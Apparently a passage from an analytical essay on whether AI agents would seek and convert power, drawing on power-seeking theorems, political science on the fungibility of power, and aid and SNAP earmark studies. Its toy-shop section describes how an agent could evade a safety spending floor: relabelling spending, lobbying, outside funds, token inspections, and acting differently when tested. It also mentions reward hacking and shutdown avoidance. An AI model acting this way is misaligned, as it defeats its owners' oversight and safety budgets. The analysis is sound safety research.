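The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) wanted a result that assumed less about the agent's goals and environment. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* considers an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events leading to a final outcome. Every plan gives the agent a lottery over outcomes, so we can describe a position by the set of lotteries it makes available. The agent maximizes expected utility and may have any utility function over the outcomes.

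Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its goals. The draw must not favor any outcome over another or rule out any range of utility functions. He excludes agents that value every outcome equally, since they effectively have no goals. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

Suppose our agent will finish exactly one leaflet this month, in Spanish, Hindi or Polish, with a one-in-three chance of each. A Hindi translation service offers the agent a voucher that would let it move ten percentage points of probability from Polish to Hindi. Because using the voucher is optional, the agent would have some new lotteries over languages to choose from in addition to those it already had.

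Tarsney's Proposition 1 covers this case. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. An agent that prefers Hindi to Polish takes the voucher, while one that prefers Polish has no use for it and takes it half the time. If a random agent is never indifferent between languages, it therefore takes the voucher three times in four.

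Now suppose someone offers the agent cash instead, which it can use to move ten percentage points of probability from any language to any other. An agent with utilities of 1 for Spanish, 0.5 for Hindi and 0 for Polish had an expected utility of 0.5 before the offer. Moving ten points from Polish to Spanish raises that to 0.6. The best move depends on the agent's preferences, but any agent that doesn't value all three languages equally can make a move that helps.

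This is an instance of Proposition 2. If a position widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, a random agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney's proof generalizes the example. The stronger position offers the best lottery available in the weaker one, along with every lottery close to it. The agent can therefore shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and get a lottery better than anything in the weaker position.

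The voucher and the cash both add options, but only the cash is fungible, and so useful whatever the agent wants. The agent should also be willing to take a risk to get it. With the utilities above, it would accept any chance below one in six of ending up with the Polish leaflet if it otherwise got the cash. An agent that prefers Polish to Hindi wouldn't take any risk for the voucher.

Tarsney suggests money, energy and compute as examples of resources that could expand an agent's options in every direction. But he calls the connection tenuous, because assuming that they help with any end "involves quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices involve trade-offs. The agent that spends a week earning cash can't spend that week translating, so it gains some lotteries and loses others. Neither proposition then applies, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can cover every such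 case. He also notes that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, in which case even Proposition 2 couldn't guarantee that it would choose to do so.

The propositions also don't imply that one agent's gain is another's loss. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to become at least partly competitive once people want different things and won't give way.

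### What the theorems assume about conversion

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the core of these arguments as an inequality. If an agent gains new options, keeps all its old ones and gives up nothing else, the best result it can achieve is at least as good as before. They add that acquiring resources in practice may take time, change the environment or provoke responses from others. An agent has to account for these drawbacks before it can tell whether a resource is worth having.

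In the Bit Universe, a unit of energy from h is worth as much in another region as a unit produced there, and it arrives by the next step. If half the energy from h were lost on the way, burning all of h would yield only two usable units. The agent could then reach seven ones by also burning one zero elsewhere, so it would still strip h, but its gain would be one instead of two. If three quarters were lost, the agent could not do better than six ones and would have no reason to touch h.

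Requiring a fixed amount of energy to enter h can have the same effect, much as Benson-Tilsen and Soares let an agent spend resources on travel to new regions. If entry requires one unit, the agent burns a zero elsewhere, takes four units from h and finishes with seven ones. If entry requires two units, it finishes with six, which is no better than staying out. The two ones the agent loses by staying out therefore also limit how much it will spend to enter. Builders can keep an agent out of h without making entry impossible if they can make it require enough energy.

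Turner and colleagues include the ease of conversion in their map of states. If an agent can get from "has money" to "has a checked leaflet", the map already contains an action that leads from one to the other. The theorem shows that most goals favor positions with more of these connections. Anyone applying the theorem to money has to establish separately that these connections exist and how long they take to use.

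In Tarsney's case, the phrase "in every direction" contains the assumption. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if power means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, it is trivially worth having. Tarsney replies that his propositions are elementary but still informative, because they imply that agents will make sacrifices or take risks to be in such a position. That seems right, but the propositions can't show that a given resource puts an agent in that position. If the Hindi and Polish translators refuse to work for a machine, the agent's cash can buy only a better chance of a Spanish leaflet, so an agent that likes Spanish least has no reason to want the cash.

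## The case against: power is tied to particular people, tasks and settings

Critics of the case for conversion raise two independent objections. The first is about *convertibility*: some critics doubt that an agent can exchange a gain in one area for much in another. For example, an agent with money still can't hire a translator who refuses to work for a machine. The second is about *motivation*: other critics accept that the exchange is possible, but doubt that most agents would want to make it or would carry it very far.

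### Power as the money of politics

Political scientists were arguing about convertibility decades before AI researchers did. In 1927, as Baldwin recounts, G. E. G. Catlin wrote that the main obstacle to a science of politics was the lack of a standard unit of value, like money in economics. In the 1960s Parsons and Deutsch proposed that power itself could serve as that unit.

Deutsch described a simple trade in which some households support a ruler who promises a particular decision they want, such as a new road. He compared this to barter. In a more developed system, people give their leaders general loyalty, and the leaders take general responsibility, even for decisions that some supporters dislike. Deutsch thought power then works as a currency, because it makes enforceable decisions easier to exchange for dependable support. Parsons also described power as a circulating medium, and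 he thought no complex political system could run on barter.

Parsons compared political groups to banks. A citizen who joins a party or votes for it deposits support, and the leaders can lend some of it to causes the citizen never specifically approved. This can increase the total amount of power, much as bank lending increases the amount of money. Like banks, the leaders are in trouble if everyone wants their deposits back at once. Baldwin found this idea promising but added that leaders can't lend support they don't have, and that the total grows only if those who receive the support trust the system enough to deposit it again. Similarly, if banks must keep 20 percent of deposits in reserve, a deposit of $10 million can lead to $40 million in new loans, but only if borrowers put the money back into banks.

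He rejected most of the rest of the analogy, starting with the account of barter. He argued that people barter when they trade directly for things they want to use, whereas in a monetary trade they accept something because they can pass it on. How specific the things are doesn't matter. Someone who swaps a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods is still bartering, and so are citizens who swap general loyalty for general leadership.

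Baldwin's second point was about measurement. Deutsch admitted that nobody can count power exactly, but thought we could estimate it from the number of supporters, voters or soldiers. Baldwin replied that people without money could estimate purchasing power the same way, by counting pigs and sacks of wheat. But they had no common unit of value, and politics still has none. A party may have forty seats in parliament, two governors and a friendly newspaper, but there is no accepted way to state the newspaper's value in seats. A party leader who could trade a committee seat for an endorsement therefore has to guess how their values compare, whereas the hospital administrator Robert could compare his wards in dollars.

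Finally, the closest things politics has to money work only in narrow settings. Baldwin suggests that these are the symbols of legitimate authority, such as titles, uniforms, badges and votes. When a town's representative pins a sheriff's badge on John Wayne in a western, Wayne gains power along with the badge. Even an impostor in a police uniform may be able to give orders for a while. But people obey the badge on only a few matters and in only one place.

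Parsons thought a complex political system needed a more general medium than narrowly defined authority. Baldwin compared this argument to theories that bumblebees can't fly, since constitutional states seem to manage without such a medium. Baldwin thought narrow authority protects limited government, but it also makes one kind of power harder to convert into another. If a tax inspector's authority covers only taxes, someone who takes over the tax office doesn't also gain control of the courts.

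These objections weaken Parsons and Deutsch more than they weaken the case for conversion, because agents can convert by barter. In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin gives the example of a country that trades foreign aid for support at the United Nations, which turns wealth into influence without any political currency. He also explains that a price tag saves buyers and sellers the work of finding out what the other would accept. A UN vote has no price tag, so the countries must bargain, and the next vote may cost twice as much or not be for sale. We should therefore expect conversion to be slower and less predictable in politics than in a market. An AI system that could negotiate with thousands of people with little effort might find more of these bargains, but it still wouldn't have a standard price.

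Baldwin attributes power's lack of a unit of measurement to a lack of agreement, whereas Parsons thought the hierarchical nature of power made it harder to measure. If Baldwin is right, some future political system could have something closer to money, and he asks under what conditions that might happen.

### Whether military force is fungible

Parsons and Deutsch also held that physical force backs power as gold backs paper money. Baldwin thought they were wrong about both gold and force. Gold is valuable because people want it, and when he was writing, American law didn't allow people to pay their debts in it. How easily force converts into other assets similarly depends on the society.

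Baldwin later gave examples of how badly power can convert from one use to another. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were little help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea captured in 1968. He points out that a resource can even become a liability. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose, and a country's nuclear weapons make it harder to get one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General. He thinks money, information and allies can become liabilities too. His best historical example is Vietnam, where the United States couldn't achieve its goals despite having the most military power in the world.

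The political scientist Robert Art argued instead, in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), that military power is useful well beyond military matters. Baldwin responded with *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art replied in the same issue of the journal *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

Perhaps the best example for Art's side is from the 1960s, when American military protection of West Germany helped the United States obtain support for the dollar. West Germany relied on American troops for its defense, while the United States worried that foreign central banks would exchange their dollars for American gold. In 1967, during negotiations over the cost of the troops, the West German central bank promised in writing not to do so.

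But the same army had no such effect on France, which had been buying American gold for years and had left NATO's military command in 1966. The United States could convert protection into monetary support only with a partner that both wanted protection and held dollars, which is the double coincidence of wants that barter requires. The two examples are compatible, since force can be convertible in some relationships and nearly useless in others. Baldwin treated fungibility as a matter of degree. He recommended assuming less of it as a working assumption, because he thought students of international politics usually assumed too much.

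### When more power depends on what the agent wants

Baldwin compares judging a state's power to judging whether an architect has enough building materials, where it helps to know first whether the architect is planning a birdhouse or a cathedral. Tarsney proves a similar result about agents in his Proposition 5, which implies that no ranking of every possible situation by power can reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

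Suppose our agent will finish one leaflet, in Spanish, Hindi, Polish or Arabic. It has to choose between two kinds of influence over the language:

- Option A is a veto. The agent rules out one language, and the other three are equally likely.
- Option B is a boost. The agent gives one language a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

If each language has a utility of either 1 or 0, the agent's expected utility is the probability of getting a language with utility 1.

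| Languages the agent likes | Score with the veto | Score with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four | 1 | 5/6 |
| Two of the four | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One of the four | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only Polish can veto Polish and be sure of a good result, whereas the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of Polish. An agent that likes only Hindi prefers the boost, because a veto would still leave two languages it dislikes.

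If nearly all agents were easy to please, nearly all would choose the veto, and if nearly all were hard to please, nearly all would choose the boost. Both populations are consistent with complete ignorance in Tarsney's sense, because neither favors a particular language and both leave some chance of every other kind of agent. Ranking either option above the other therefore gives the wrong prediction for one of the two populations.

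Tarsney considers a measure of power that averages the highest probability the agent can give each possible set of outcomes. With four languages, there are sixteen sets, counting the empty one, and the average is 31/48 for both the veto and the boost. Calling the two options equal doesn't help, though, because nearly everyone in either population would choose the same one. Counting rearranged goals, as Turner and colleagues do, doesn't settle the comparison either, because an agent that likes three languages still likes three however we shuffle its utilities among the languages.

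Tarsney's result is mainly about motivation, since which option gives an agent more power depends on what the agent wants. This makes agents harder to predict, but it doesn't stop them from converting one kind of power into another. Each agent can still rank the veto and the boost for itself. Suppose two agents have a leaflet each. The one that is easy to please has a boost, and the one that is hard to please has a veto. If they swap, the first goes from 5/6 to 1 and the second from 1/3 to 1/2. The differences in what agents want rule out a general ranking, but they also give these two a reason to trade if they can transfer their influence to each other. Baldwin's sheriff can't hand his badge to someone in the next county, so his obstacle is convertibility.

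### The exception for near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for *absolute power*, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than having absolute power, whether it is easy or hard to please. He thinks absolute power is very unlikely in practice. But small changes in an agent's options make only small changes in its expected utility, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

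Suppose the agent could give any language a 97 percent probability and each of the others 1 percent. If it likes only Hindi, its score rises from 1/2 with the boost to 0.97. It would accept up to about a 48 percent risk of ending up with a language it dislikes, if it otherwise got this much control. But an agent that dislikes only Polish would score 0.99, slightly less than it gets from the veto. This fits Tarsney's qualification that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the pursuit is very costly.

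How useful the exception is depends on the kind of world we expect. If one AI system has a good chance of controlling nearly everything, knowing whether it wants a veto or a boost matters much less. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, with many powerful agents, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and usually means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. He thinks that in such a world, knowing that power is generally useful may help us relatively little in predicting what AI agents will do.

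### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that money and power are useful for many goals. He objects to what people infer from this, and separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
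3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows the gap between the first claim and the second. The money would be useful, but robbery would damage his other goals. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want to be paid, few would commit serious crimes for money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

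This objection is about motivation, since Thorstad could spend the stolen money as easily as his salary. He also mostly addresses the third claim, whereas conversion requires only the second. He says he very much hopes to be paid every month, and when a philosopher teaches for a salary and spends it on rent, they convert success in one domain into something in another. His argument therefore counts much more against extreme conversion than against ordinary conversion.

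Defenders of the third claim often appeal to *misalignment*, meaning that an AI system has goals its designers didn't intend or people wouldn't want. Thorstad replies that the degree matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. Misalignment supports the third claim only if the system cares far too little about people losing power, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs the loss.

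Thorstad grants that training can go wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that visibly needed water, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were simple systems, and he expects more capable ones with broader training to make fewer such mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible if it were superintelligent, and whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that it could recognize what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task that rewards it for ignoring such reasons.

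### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad also argues that the formal results on power-seeking don't fill the gap. Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions favor paths with more options, and so tend to favor avoiding shutdown, because shutdown leaves the agent in a single state. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

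If agents would enter Dreamland, people could make them harmless by offering it to them. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states in a region isn't a good guide to whether an agent wants to go there. But then it isn't clear why agents should avoid shutdown just because it is only one state.

This is a good argument against predicting behavior by counting options, but it is weaker when we know what the agent wants. If the bookshop agent's owner scores it only on accurate leaflets, it gains nothing from counting sheep and can get more leaflets with more cash. We can see this without considering any other reward function.

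Thorstad also argues that a set of values can be unlikely even if it is a simple rearrangement of a likely one. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but his upbringing and moral learning made those values much less likely than his own. Similarly, designers and training data make some goals more likely than others in an AI system. The theorems don't address how large this effect of training is.

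Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises the same issue about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent strips a region it doesn't care about. The weight the agent gives to the region where people live comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. Thorstad says they could make this weight large, which would give the agent a reason to bring resources into the region. The reply is that a large weight isn't enough, because designers also have to get the agent to value the right things there. An agent in the Bit Universe that cares a lot about a region still fills it with ones, even if its inhabitants would prefer zeros.

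Thorstad also suggests that the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or by its square. If the probability is 10 percent, an act worth 100 counts as 10, or as 1 with the square. This penalty makes a possible catastrophe less attractive but doesn't rule it out. An act worth 10,000 with the same probability still counts as 100 even with the square, so it beats a harmless act worth 50. Thorstad's alternative is to have the agent ignore every act for which this probability falls below some threshold. That rules out such acts regardless of their utility, as long as the agent's estimates are accurate.

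### What agents with random desires would do

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also distinguishes between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. The example combines the objection about convertibility (how much time it takes to earn a billion dollars) with the one about motivation (how much he minds losing that time).

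Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He treats the desirability of each possible world as a random number. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and high and low values are equally likely. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings in a lot of money. With more acts or later decisions, Gallow finds three biases.

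The first bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known outcome and another leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The value of the second act is an average of four random numbers, so it tends to be closer to the middle. If the numbers come from the same normal distribution, its standard deviation is half as large. When there are many acts to choose from, the act with the known outcome is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance.

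The agent's second bias is toward keeping its current desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to choose the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two random numbers, while changing them gives it only one. When all three numbers come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

The third is toward acts that allow more choices later. An agent that can take the first of five prizes or wait for the others will usually wait, because the first is its favorite only one time in five. Gallow warns that this isn't the same as a desire to survive. Suppose the agent can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again after each round it survives. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play, because most of the available plans begin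 with playing.

Gallow finds no general bias toward acquiring resources, while Tarsney proves that almost every agent would take cash that expanded its options in every direction. The results differ partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, so the bookshop agent would care only about the leaflet's language. Gallow also lets the agent care about how it got there, so a Hindi leaflet after a week of earning money and a Hindi leaflet without it are different outcomes, and the agent may strongly prefer one. Tarsney says that if we know nothing about an agent, it is natural to suppose that it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. On that assumption, agents may still choose more power more often than not.

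Gallow's third bias also favours earning money when money actually gives the agent more choices. Suppose the agent can have a Spanish leaflet now, or first earn some cash and then choose between Spanish, Hindi and Polish. There are four outcomes in Gallow's sense, and three of them require earning the cash first. If their values are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent earns the cash three times out of four. But if the Hindi and Polish translators won't work for a machine, the cash can lead only to Spanish, and the agent earns it only half the time.

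## Separate budgets and spending floors when money can be moved

The simplest objective firewall reserves money for each objective, as when the bookshop's owner sets aside $500 for leaflets. This rule limits what the agent may do with the account but doesn't change what it wants, so any reason it had to move the money remains.

### What a spending floor costs the agent

Suppose an agent runs a toy shop with a budget of 100 units. It spends x on sales and y on checking that the toys are safe, and it tries to maximize this score:

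10√x + 10√y

Without a spending floor, the agent spends 50 on safety checks and 50 on sales, because at that split one more unit adds the same amount to either term of its score. Its score is about 141.4. The owner gives safety more weight than it has in the score, so she sets a floor of 70 for safety checks. The agent now spends exactly 70 on checks and 30 on sales, and its score falls to about 138.4.

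At this split, the last unit spent on sales adds 5/√30, or about 0.913, while the last unit spent on safety adds 5/√70, or about 0.598. If the owner relaxed the floor slightly, the agent could move money from safety to sales and gain the difference, about 0.315 per unit. This is the shadow price of the floor, and it depends on how strict the floor is:

| Floor for safety | Left for sales | Score | Shadow price of the floor |
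|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 141.4 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 140.7 | 0.145 |
| 70 | 30 | 138.4 | 0.315 |
| 80 | 20 | 134.2 | 0.559 |
| 90 | 10 | 126.5 | 1.054 |

A floor of 50 doesn't constrain the agent because it would spend that much on safety anyway. Raising the floor above 50 puts more money into safety, but it also gives the agent a stronger reason to get around the rule.

The agent can get around the floor by reclassifying spending. If it can record a photo shoot for the catalog as a product inspection, each unit it relabels helps it as much as lowering the floor by one unit. It can also lobby the owner for a lower floor. It would give up as much as 4 of its 100 units to remove the floor, since it could still score 138.4 with an unrestricted budget of 96.

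The agent can also look for outside funds. An extra unit of money would add about 0.707 to its score without the floor, but 0.913 with it, because the agent can then spend the whole unit on sales. The floor therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to borrow or to sell its customer list.

We can't infer from the shadow price whether the agent can evade the floor, or whether it also has preferences about obeying its owner, as some designs try to instill.

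### How an earmark leaks

Now suppose there is no floor, and a donor gives the shop 20 units "for safety". The agent still controls its own 100. It spends the donor's 20 on safety checks, adds 40 of its own, and spends the other 60 on sales. The receipts will show that the whole gift went to safety, but total safety spending rises only from 50 to 60, so the gift added 10 units of checks instead of 20.

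The agent would have made the same split if the donor had given it 20 units of unrestricted cash. An earmark binds only if it is larger than what the agent would choose to spend on that purpose if all its money were unrestricted. In this example, the gift would have to exceed 100. With a gift of 120, the agent would like to spend 110 on each objective, but it has to spend 120 on safety and has only its own 100 for sales. If the agent didn't care about safety, even a gift of one unit would bind.

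A spending floor can increase how much of a donor's gift for safety ends up funding sales. Suppose the owner requires the agent to spend at least 70 on safety and counts the donor's gift of 20 toward that floor. The agent was spending 70 of the shop's own money on safety, and now it needs to spend only 50. If it moves the other 20 to sales, safety spending stays at 70 and sales spending rises from 30 to 50, so the whole gift has in effect gone to sales. The owner can prevent this by counting only the shop's own money toward the floor.

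A donor could instead insist that the agent keep spending 50 of its own on safety, for a total of 70. Donors of foreign aid sometimes try this, using a government's past budgets to estimate what it would have spent without them. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, explain why this approach often fails. Governments' incomes vary from year to year, several donors may fund the same government without coordinating, and some aid never passes through the budget. The first problem arises if the toy shop's own budget grows to 140. It would then spend 70 on safety without any gift. With the gift it spends 80, including 60 of its own, so it meets the donor's condition even though the gift raises safety spending by only 10.

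Matching works better. If the donor adds about 0.35 units for each unit the agent spends on safety from its own money, safety becomes cheaper for the agent. The agent then spends about 57 of its own money, the donor adds about 20, and safety spending rises to about 77. The donor pays the same as before, but safety spending rises by 27 instead of 10.

### Foreign aid

Feyzioglu and colleagues used annual data from 1971 to 1990 to study how governments used aid. Across 38 countries, a dollar of aid raised total government spending by 33 cents, and the rest went to tax relief. In a sample of 14 countries with fuller records, a dollar of aid raised spending by 95 cents.

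They also looked at low-interest loans that donors had earmarked for particular sectors in those 14 countries. They compared how much a government's spending on a sector rose with each dollar of such a loan and with each dollar from other sources. If an earmark has no effect, the two increases should be the same.

| Sector | Rise per dollar from other sources | Rise per dollar lent for the sector |
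|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | 10 cents | 92 cents |
| Energy | 1 cent | 36 cents |
| Agriculture | 3 cents | about zero |

The transport loans stayed almost entirely in transport, while the agriculture loans seem to have freed governments' own money for other uses. The results for education varied with the method, and those for health were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Feyzioglu and colleagues found no sign that governments diverted the loans to their armed forces. They weren't sure why transport was different, but suggested that transport loans often require matching funds, and that a road or port is a large, indivisible project that leaves a government little spending of its own to cut.

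A study of one project can measure what a government built. Van de Walle and Mu's *Fungibility and the flypaper effect of project aid* (2007) used local surveys to study a World Bank project that paid to rehabilitate rural roads in Vietnam. Communities in the project rehabilitated less road than the donor intended but built more new road. The World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for?* reports no effect on other kinds of infrastructure, so the diverted money stayed within the transport sector. The toy shop's agent could similarly meet its safety floor with whichever checks also help sales.

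The estimated size of a leak can depend heavily on the method. In *Do Donors Get What They Paid For?*, an earlier study of the same project, van de Walle and Cratty first compared changes in project areas with changes elsewhere, and the aid seemed to have added almost nothing. When they accounted for the project areas not being chosen at random, the estimated displacement fell to about a third of the aid.

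Health aid raises another measurement problem. Oxfam's *What is the impact of aid on overall health spending?* (2010) describes a *Lancet* article claiming that governments shift between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money elsewhere for each dollar of health aid. But *Is foreign aid fungible?* shows that estimates can be biased if they don't separate aid that appears in the government's budget from aid that doesn't. If a donor pays a medical adviser directly, the money never enters the government's accounts, and a researcher who expects to find it there may conclude that the government diverted it.

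AidData's *How does foreign aid change public spending in a country?* describes an experiment in Malawi that avoided most of these problems. Researchers asked 460 members of parliament and local councilors to distribute real school supplies, and told a random selection of them which schools already had foreign aid projects. Politicians who learned of a project were 22 to 29 percent less likely to give that school anything. They didn't favor their supporters or relatives any more than the other politicians did, and many explained their choices by pointing to schools that donors had neglected. Donors might well approve of this kind of conversion, since politicians often know better than donors which schools are in need.

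### The flypaper effect

Governments also receive grants with no earmark. A dollar of such a grant makes a state's residents collectively a dollar richer, so economic theory predicts that the state will spend as much of it as it would if their incomes had risen by a dollar, and return the rest through lower taxes. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) reports that this would mean extra spending of 5 to 10 percent of the grant in most US states, yet some estimates of the actual increase are near 100 percent. The economist Arthur Okun named this the flypaper effect because the money seems to stick where it hits.

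Grants may go to places that would have spent more anyway. Inman (2008), in a review also called *The Flypaper Effect*, describes several studies that address this problem. In Sweden, municipalities qualified for extra aid if they lost more than 2 percent of their population to out-migration over ten years. Researchers compared municipalities just above and just below this threshold and found that the extra aid raised spending by its full amount, with no tax relief. But American school districts that received more federal aid for poor pupils spent all of it in the first year, and within three years had returned most of it to local taxpayers.

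A more recent survey, *On the effects of intergovernmental grants* (Lago and colleagues, 2024), reports that the effect weakened in some early studies that corrected for how governments allocate grants. Newer, better-designed studies in Italy, the Netherlands and Germany again find that spending rises almost one for one with grants. The effect seems to be real, though the American case shows that it doesn't always last.

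Inman thinks politics is the best explanation, because officials may want to spend more than voters would like, and voters can't write a contract that covers every decision. In New York State, large school districts spent all of their grants, while in smaller districts a grant had about the same effect on spending as a rise in residents' incomes. Lago and colleagues describe another explanation, in which governments behave rationally. Taxes are costly to collect and discourage useful activity, so a government can pay for public services more cheaply with a dollar already in the treasury than with one it would have to raise.

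The political explanation is that money stays where it is sent because whoever receives it wants to keep it, which doesn't always help the donor. In Uganda, district officials used to keep 85 cents of each dollar that the central government allocated to schools. Inman reports that the officials' share fell to 15 cents after the government published the amounts and gave village councils the power to monitor the spending.

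### Food benefits

The strongest evidence that people respect earmarks comes from grocery spending. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income American households a monthly benefit that they can spend only on food. Suppose a household that already spends $400 a month on food starts to receive $200 in benefits. It can buy half its food with the benefits, which frees $200 of cash for rent or clothes. As in the toy shop, the restriction binds only if the household would otherwise spend less on food than its benefits cover. Most recipients spend more, so theory predicts that they will treat SNAP as cash. Other research suggests that poor households spend at most 10 cents of an extra dollar of cash on food.

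Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, tested this with the purchases of nearly half a million regular customers of a US grocery chain between 2006 and 2012. They looked at what happened when households joined the program, when households left it (often after a multiple of six months, because recipients have to renew their eligibility), and when Congress changed the benefits. With all three methods, they found that each dollar of benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents.

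For comparison, they used changes in gasoline prices, which left the same households with more or less cash for everything else. Food spending hardly changed. The difference between benefits and cash also held for households that had already been spending more on food than they later received in benefits, so the restriction should have made no difference to them.

Estimates of the amount vary. Hastings and Shapiro cite earlier work on the introduction of food stamps that found an increase of 16 to 32 cents per dollar and couldn't rule out that people treated the stamps as cash. The customers in their own study all shopped at one chain and weren't nationally representative. But an analysis of the emergency benefits paid during the COVID-19 pandemic, summarized in Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, also found an increase of roughly 50 cents per dollar.

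Hastings and Shapiro attribute the result to *mental accounting*, the habit of treating money differently according to where it came from. Households on SNAP used fewer coupons and bought fewer cheap store brands, but only for items they could buy with benefits. In the model Hastings and Shapiro fitted to the data, a household would give up 0.84 percent of its monthly consumption to avoid the psychological discomfort of moving $100 away from its usual food spending. Still, the earmark raised food spending by only part of the benefit, because 40 to 50 cents of each dollar of benefits replaced money the household would have spent on food anyway.

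### Whether earmarks would hold for an AI agent

Mental accounting is the reason least likely to carry over to an optimizer. If the toy shop's agent treated the donor's 20 units as a true addition to safety, it would spend 70 on checks and 50 on sales and score about 154.4. By moving 10 units from checks to sales, it scores about 154.9. A busy family might not notice a gain of about a third of a percent, or might think it not worth the trouble, but an optimizer that can calculate the gain will take it. A language model might pick up people's budgeting habits from their writing, but if developers then train it to raise its score, they reward it for dropping those habits.

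An agent that manages the account will also know about the gift, because it sees every deposit. The politicians in Malawi changed their decisions only because somebody told them about the aid. The agent can also revise its plan before each purchase, whereas the American school districts took up to three years to pass most of their extra aid on to taxpayers.

The political explanation could apply to AI systems if different agents controlled the two budgets. An agent that ran only the safety checks and was scored only on safety would want to keep the donor's money for the same reason an official wants to keep a grant. The sales agent couldn't simply take the money, though the two might still bargain over it. When one agent controls both budgets and has one score, no other agent defends the safety money.

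Making it costly to move money should restrain an optimizer at least as well as it restrains a government, because the optimizer will take the cost into account. Suppose the toy shop's agent starts with 50 units for sales and 70 for safety, including the gift, and loses a share of whatever it moves out of safety. At that split, a unit is worth 0.707 in sales and 0.598 in safety, so a loss of 16 percent is enough to keep the agent from moving any. Matching safety spending should also work, because it changes what the agent gains from that spending and doesn't rely on the agent respecting a label.

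The shop's owner may also have an advantage over aid donors, who can't observe what a government would have spent without them. She can run a copy of the agent with the same accounts but no gift, and use the result as her baseline. This works only if the copy behaves as the real agent would, and it may not if it can tell it is being tested. She also has to check what the money buys, since the agent could meet a floor of 70 by paying for inspections that every toy passes.

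## Agents designed not to trade one objective for another

The toy shop's owner has to anticipate every way around her spending floor, because her agent still gains by moving the money. An agent that gained nothing by moving it would have no reason to look for loopholes. This is the main argument for building a firewall into an agent's objectives instead of its budget. The advantage grows as agents become more capable, because they will find more ways around a rule but won't necessarily want anything new.

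Researchers have proposed several designs meant to keep an agent from trading one objective for another. Each rules out a particular exchange but leaves the agent some other way to trade, often through a shared resource such as money.

### Strict priority

Suppose the toy shop's agent ranks safety above sales in a lexicographic ordering. It prefers whichever plan has the higher safety score and uses sales only to break ties.

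Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out when a designer needs such an ordering. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. This violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, because no mixture of the best safe outcome and the disaster is exactly as good as a middling safe outcome. So a single utility number can't represent the agent's preferences, but a pair of numbers can. The first is the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the second is the expected utility if the agent avoids it.

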